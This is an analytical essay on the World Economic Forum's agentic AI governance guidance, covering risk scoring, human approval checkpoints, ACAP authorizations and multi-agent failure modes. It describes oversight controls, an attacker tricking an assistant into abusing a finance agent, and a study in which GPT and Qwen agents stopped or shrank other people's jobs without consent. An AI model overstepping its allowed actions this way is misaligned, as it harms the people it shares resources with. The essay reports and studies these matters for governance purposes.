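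Weighting the score by autonomy may also count autonomy twice. In the analysis step, the World Economic Forum already tells assessors to consider autonomy and authority when they estimate likelihood and impact. Suppose they raise the likelihood of entering a closed road from 2 to 3 because there is no driver to correct the mistake. This makes the score 1.5 times as high. An autonomy weight of 1.5 then raises it to 2.25 times the original for the same reason.

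A stricter limit on acceptable risk would provide a safety margin more openly and without changing the ranking, though an assessor could defend this method as a deliberate margin for systems that nobody fully understands.

### Waymo's good average and its freeway problem

The driverless taxi company Waymo shows why a vehicle also needs separate assessments for different roads. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

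On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted, so these incidents would not have appeared in a count of injury crashes. They don't make the 82% figure wrong, but they show that it can't replace a risk assessment of freeway construction zones. Assessors could catch this in the first of the five steps by treating city streets, open freeways and freeway closures as separate contexts. Keeping the cars off freeways also fits the World Economic Forum's advice to restrict where an agent operates, for example by confining a robot to a controlled zone.

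### How much risk is too much

Even with a perfect set of scores, someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The World Economic Forum concedes that setting clear thresholds and applying them consistently "remains a central challenge". Waymo's crash record, for example, would meet almost any threshold based on human drivers, but its cars still could not handle a closed freeway.

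The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook proposes that the adopter assign each deployment to a risk tier, set thresholds for that tier with the developers and domain experts, and release the agent only if it meets them. The tiers should match the impact categories and approval limits that the organisation already uses for other risks. The evidence can include comparisons with human performance. The playbook gives no numerical thresholds, which is understandable in guidance for every industry, but this leaves the hardest part, choosing them, to the adopter.

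For some agents, the adopter can calculate the highest acceptable error rate. Suppose an online shop will tolerate $120 a day in wrong refunds, and its agent pays 400 refunds a day averaging $30. The agent can get four wrong, or 1%. If the shop raises the refund limit and the average rises to $300, the acceptable rate drops to 0.1%. A taxi company can't do the same calculation for injuries without putting a price on them, and its passengers and regulators may not accept that price.

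## Which safeguards the paper asks for and what it leaves open

After testing an agent and assessing its risks, a company has to decide how to control it. The World Economic Forum lists nine safeguards as a minimum for every agent. Access control, legal checks and testing limit what the agent can do. Logs, identifiers and explanations help people find out what it did. The other three let people supervise the agent, take over its work and eventually retire it.

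The paper's example is a personal assistant that works across email, calendars, messaging and company software. At first it only drafts emails, and later it may send them. The right-hand column below shows what each safeguard could mean once the assistant can send emails.

| Safeguard | What the company does | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Gives the agent only the access its task requires | It can open its owner's mailbox but not a colleague's |
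| Legal and compliance | Checks privacy law and assesses the impact on data protection | The company checks which customer data may appear in emails |
| Testing and validation | Runs trials without live data, filters inputs and outputs, and arranges outside audits | It writes to dummy addresses first, and a filter stops bank details from going out |
| Monitoring and logging | Logs every action and sets alerts for anomalies | An alert goes off if it sends 200 emails in an hour |
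| Traceability and identity | Gives each agent an identifier and tags its output | The log separates its emails from its owner's |
| Trustworthiness and explainability | Uses tools that help explain the agent's behaviour, and measures trust | The owner can see which message led to a reply |
| Human oversight | Decides who supervises the agent and when they step in | The owner approves sensitive emails |
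| Manual redundancy | Keeps people ready to do critical work by hand | Staff can answer urgent mail when it is off |
| Long-term management | Plans for monitoring, updates and retirement | It loses access to the mailbox when its owner leaves |

Most of this is ordinary good practice for business software, which makes it easy to adopt. The move from drafting to sending matters most for human oversight. While the assistant only drafts, no email goes out unless its owner sends it. Once the assistant can send emails itself, they can go out unread, so the company must decide which ones a person should still see. The World Economic Forum recommends human approval for "sensitive actions" but doesn't define them.

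It also recommends cutting an agent's permissions automatically when monitoring detects an anomaly, which could return the assistant to drafting.

### Approving each email or watching them go out

The World Economic Forum recommends keeping a human in the loop to approve each action in high-risk or less predictable settings. In stable or clearly defined settings, a human on the loop is enough, which means the agent acts within set limits while a person monitors it, receives alerts and can step in.

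Some settings fit both descriptions. Paying salaries, for example, is a clearly defined task, but a mistake could be very expensive. Risk should presumably take priority in such cases, though the paper doesn't say so.

On-the-loop oversight also works only if the person can step in before harm is done. Nobody can reliably take back an email a customer has already read, so an alert after sending helps only with the next email. The company could hold each outgoing email for ten minutes to give a supervisor time to stop it. How quickly an action becomes irreversible therefore matters at least as much as how stable the setting is.

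### Three levels of governance, but only one in detail

The nine safeguards make up the lowest of three levels of governance, followed by enhanced controls and then systemic risk management. The paper describes the upper two levels only by the general direction of change. Basic logs become real-time monitoring with AI assistance, checklists become predictive models, and the scope widens from one task to the effects on other systems. It does not list which enhanced controls a particular agent, such as a company's email assistant, would need.

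The paper also gives no rule for choosing a level. In its framework, the levels correspond to the agent's classification profile and are informed by the results of the risk assessment, but the profile and the results can support different levels. The assistant is a generalist with access to several systems, which suggests more governance, but tests might show that it rarely makes a harmful mistake. One company could reasonably choose the baseline for it and another enhanced controls.

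A single rule for every industry would probably be wrong for some of them, and companies can strengthen the baseline themselves by logging more or reviewing more often. Still, the paper could have included a few minimum triggers, such as automatically requiring enhanced controls for any agent that sends messages outside the company.

### One email through the 2026 playbook

In its 2026 playbook, the World Economic Forum responds with the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a written authorization for one agent in one workflow. If the same assistant works in sales and in recruitment, it needs two. An ACAP has seven sections:

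- A: the agent's identity and scope
- B: its operating context
- C: its authority and consequential events
- D: the technical controls
- E: the test evidence
- F: monitoring, incidents and changes
- G: sign-offs and re-authorization

Suppose the assistant is about to email a customer. In Section C, the company might permit internal emails about scheduling, require approval for external emails, and prohibit any email that accepts a contract. The external email also goes into the register of consequential events, with an approver and an escalation path.

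Section D puts the checkpoint into the software, where the orchestration layer can hold the email until the approver releases it. A prompt telling the assistant to ask before sending is not enough, because a language model may not follow it. The checkpoint doesn't always need a person. For example, a fixed rule could block every address not in the customer database. But the World Economic Forum does not accept AI oversight as the only protection for a critical boundary.

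The evidence goes in Section E. Before launch, the assistant must pass tests that cover its consequential events, and the results apply only to the configuration tested. The company could test it on 300 old customer emails and count the wrong recipients, leaked secrets and unauthorised promises. Section E also sets promotion gates, the results an agent needs before it gets more freedom. For example, if approvers change almost nothing for three months, the assistant might be allowed to email existing customers without approval, though approvers who had stopped reading the emails would produce the same record.

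Under Section G, the deployment owner and the accountable risk owner sign the authorization. They review it on a schedule, after an incident, and whenever something important changes, such as the agent's tools, authority or context. A new underlying model does not automatically trigger a review, although that would be safer. Instead, the team has to decide whether the new model affects the agent's scope, authority, controls or evaluation requirements.

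The ACAP is much more usable than the three levels because it connects each risky action to a control, a named person and a test. But it leaves open how strict those controls should be, because each organisation sets its own risk tiers.

### Reviewers who stop reading

Human approval also takes a lot of time. Suppose 20 employees each have an assistant that writes 60 external emails a day, and one supervisor must approve them all. That makes 1,200 emails, or ten hours of work at 30 seconds each. If the supervisor reviews only 5% of them, she can spend two minutes on each and finish in two hours, but the company then needs a good way to choose the 5%.

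The World Economic Forum acknowledges in the playbook that human oversight can fail. Reviewers get tired, agents may act faster than anyone can check, and some decisions are too complex for the supervisor to judge. People also tend to defer to a machine's recommendation, which researchers call automation bias. The playbook suggests rotating approvers, setting time limits for escalation and testing reviewers on cases with known answers.

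Testing reviewers is the most useful of these suggestions because it measures whether the checkpoint works. If a supervisor approves 8 of 20 deliberately bad emails, she catches only about 60% of such mistakes, and the company should not count her approvals as strong evidence for giving the assistant more freedom.

### Singapore's framework and company practice

Singapore published similar guidance, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, four months before the playbook. The government launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

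The framework developed by IMDA, a Singaporean agency, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives deleting data, sending communications and making payments as examples. IMDA also tells companies to audit human oversight regularly.

For the external email, Singapore's framework and the ACAP lead to nearly the same answer. The ACAP is more useful as a record because it keeps permissions, evidence and sign-offs in one document. Singapore's framework has better examples. An update on 20 May 2026 added real-world case studies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The playbook, published six days later, includes no completed ACAP.

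Documented uses and independent assessments of the World Economic Forum's 2025 framework are hard to find. The playbook names no company that has applied it. The organisation Women in AI published a summary in December 2025, but its head of partnerships, Nebahat Arslan, contributed to the paper.

*Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) provides better evidence about what companies do in general. It draws on interviews for the OECD with practitioners at 25 organisations in 11 countries. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. They mostly used agents for structured tasks where they could check the results and mistakes were limited or reversible. Many also had checkpoints where a person had to review or approve the work before the agent continued.

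This is close to what the World Economic Forum recommends, so the advice is at least practical. But 25 organisations are a small sample, and the interviews can't show whether the checkpoints catch mistakes.

### When several agents work together

The World Economic Forum discusses groups of agents in a short final chapter called "Looking ahead", although it says earlier that most agents already contain sub-agents. It describes five ways such groups can fail. The examples here involve an assistant that arranges a business trip with the help of other agents.

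| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration drift | Agents work together without shared context or rules for coordination | The booking agent never learns that the meeting has moved |
| Semantic misalignment | Two agents interpret the same instruction differently | "Be there for Friday" means a Thursday flight to one and a Friday flight to the other |
| Security and trust gaps | Agents expose data or deal with a malicious agent because they have no shared way to establish trust | The assistant sends a passport number to a fake hotel agent |
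| Cascading effects | One failure spreads through connected systems | A wrong flight date leads to a wrong hotel and a missed meeting |
| Systemic complexity | More agents, and more kinds of agent, make failures harder to predict and trace | Nobody can tell which of twelve agents introduced the wrong date |

The paper also expects "governor" or "auditor" agents to monitor and correct other agents. It warns that people may come to rely on them too much.

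### A team of agents that missed sepsis cases

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

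The agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while discharging one cost $500. Even a program that treated 27 of the sepsis patients and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't rely on tests of a single agent to predict how a team will behave, or even on tests of the same team on a different task.

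Teams did worse than the single agent in the sepsis task mainly because of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's average advantage. They explained the results of the news task less well.

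None of the World Economic Forum's five failure types covers a case where coders understand their instructions and complete their own parts, but nobody takes charge of the whole program.

The study also supports the warning about auditor agents. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change any file. An auditor agent probably needs similar power to fix the problems it finds. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so the remedy may work less well with others.

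### Separate agents for separate people

The agents in the sepsis team had a common goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead studied agents that serve different people but share a resource. They compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message each other.

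| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight AI budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, a group food order or booking, a single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

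The causes differed. With the AI budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. This fits the World Economic Forum's concern about larger groups, but the problem was inaction rather than complicated new behaviour. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the results at every team size.

The group orders are closer to orchestration drift. The special request had almost always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent could see it at checkout only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these orders met the request, compared with 46% in a rerun without the rule. When only a lead agent could check out, the figure was 47%, so having a lead made almost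 no difference.

More communication doesn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), perhaps because they could still share information through patient notes and the calendar.

Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to make people's requests conflict, so the results don't show how often agents fail in everyday use. Neither study tested malicious agents or failures that spread between companies, so they leave much of the World Economic Forum's list untested.

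### Why permission rules are not enough

The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook limits an agent called by another agent to the permissions that both hold. Suppose an assistant can read a calendar and send email, while a finance agent can send email and make payments. When the assistant calls the finance agent, the finance agent can only send email, so an attacker who tricks the assistant can't use it to get a payment from the finance agent.

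This also stops the assistant from getting a genuine invoice paid. To pay one, the company would have to either give the assistant permission to make payments, which weakens least privilege, or have a person call the finance agent.

Permissions can block an agent's actions, but they can't make it use the tools it has. The coders in the sepsis team could already test the program and edit its files. Tighter permissions would help with some other problems. For example, they could block what GPT and Qwen agents did in the budget experiment, where they stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. But the budget could still go to unimportant work while most of the agents did nothing.

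The World Economic Forum acknowledges that agents which are safe individually can break the rules as a group, so it requires one ACAP for the whole group when the agents form a single system. A company could use that ACAP to make one agent responsible for the overall result and to require tests of the whole group.

This is much harder when the agents belong to different companies. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may have different spending limits and approval rules, and the playbook offers no general way to reconcile them. If both agents use the same marketplace, its operator can impose a check, such as making them read their messages before they complete a purchase, but no single operator can do that for both agents when they deal across separate platforms.
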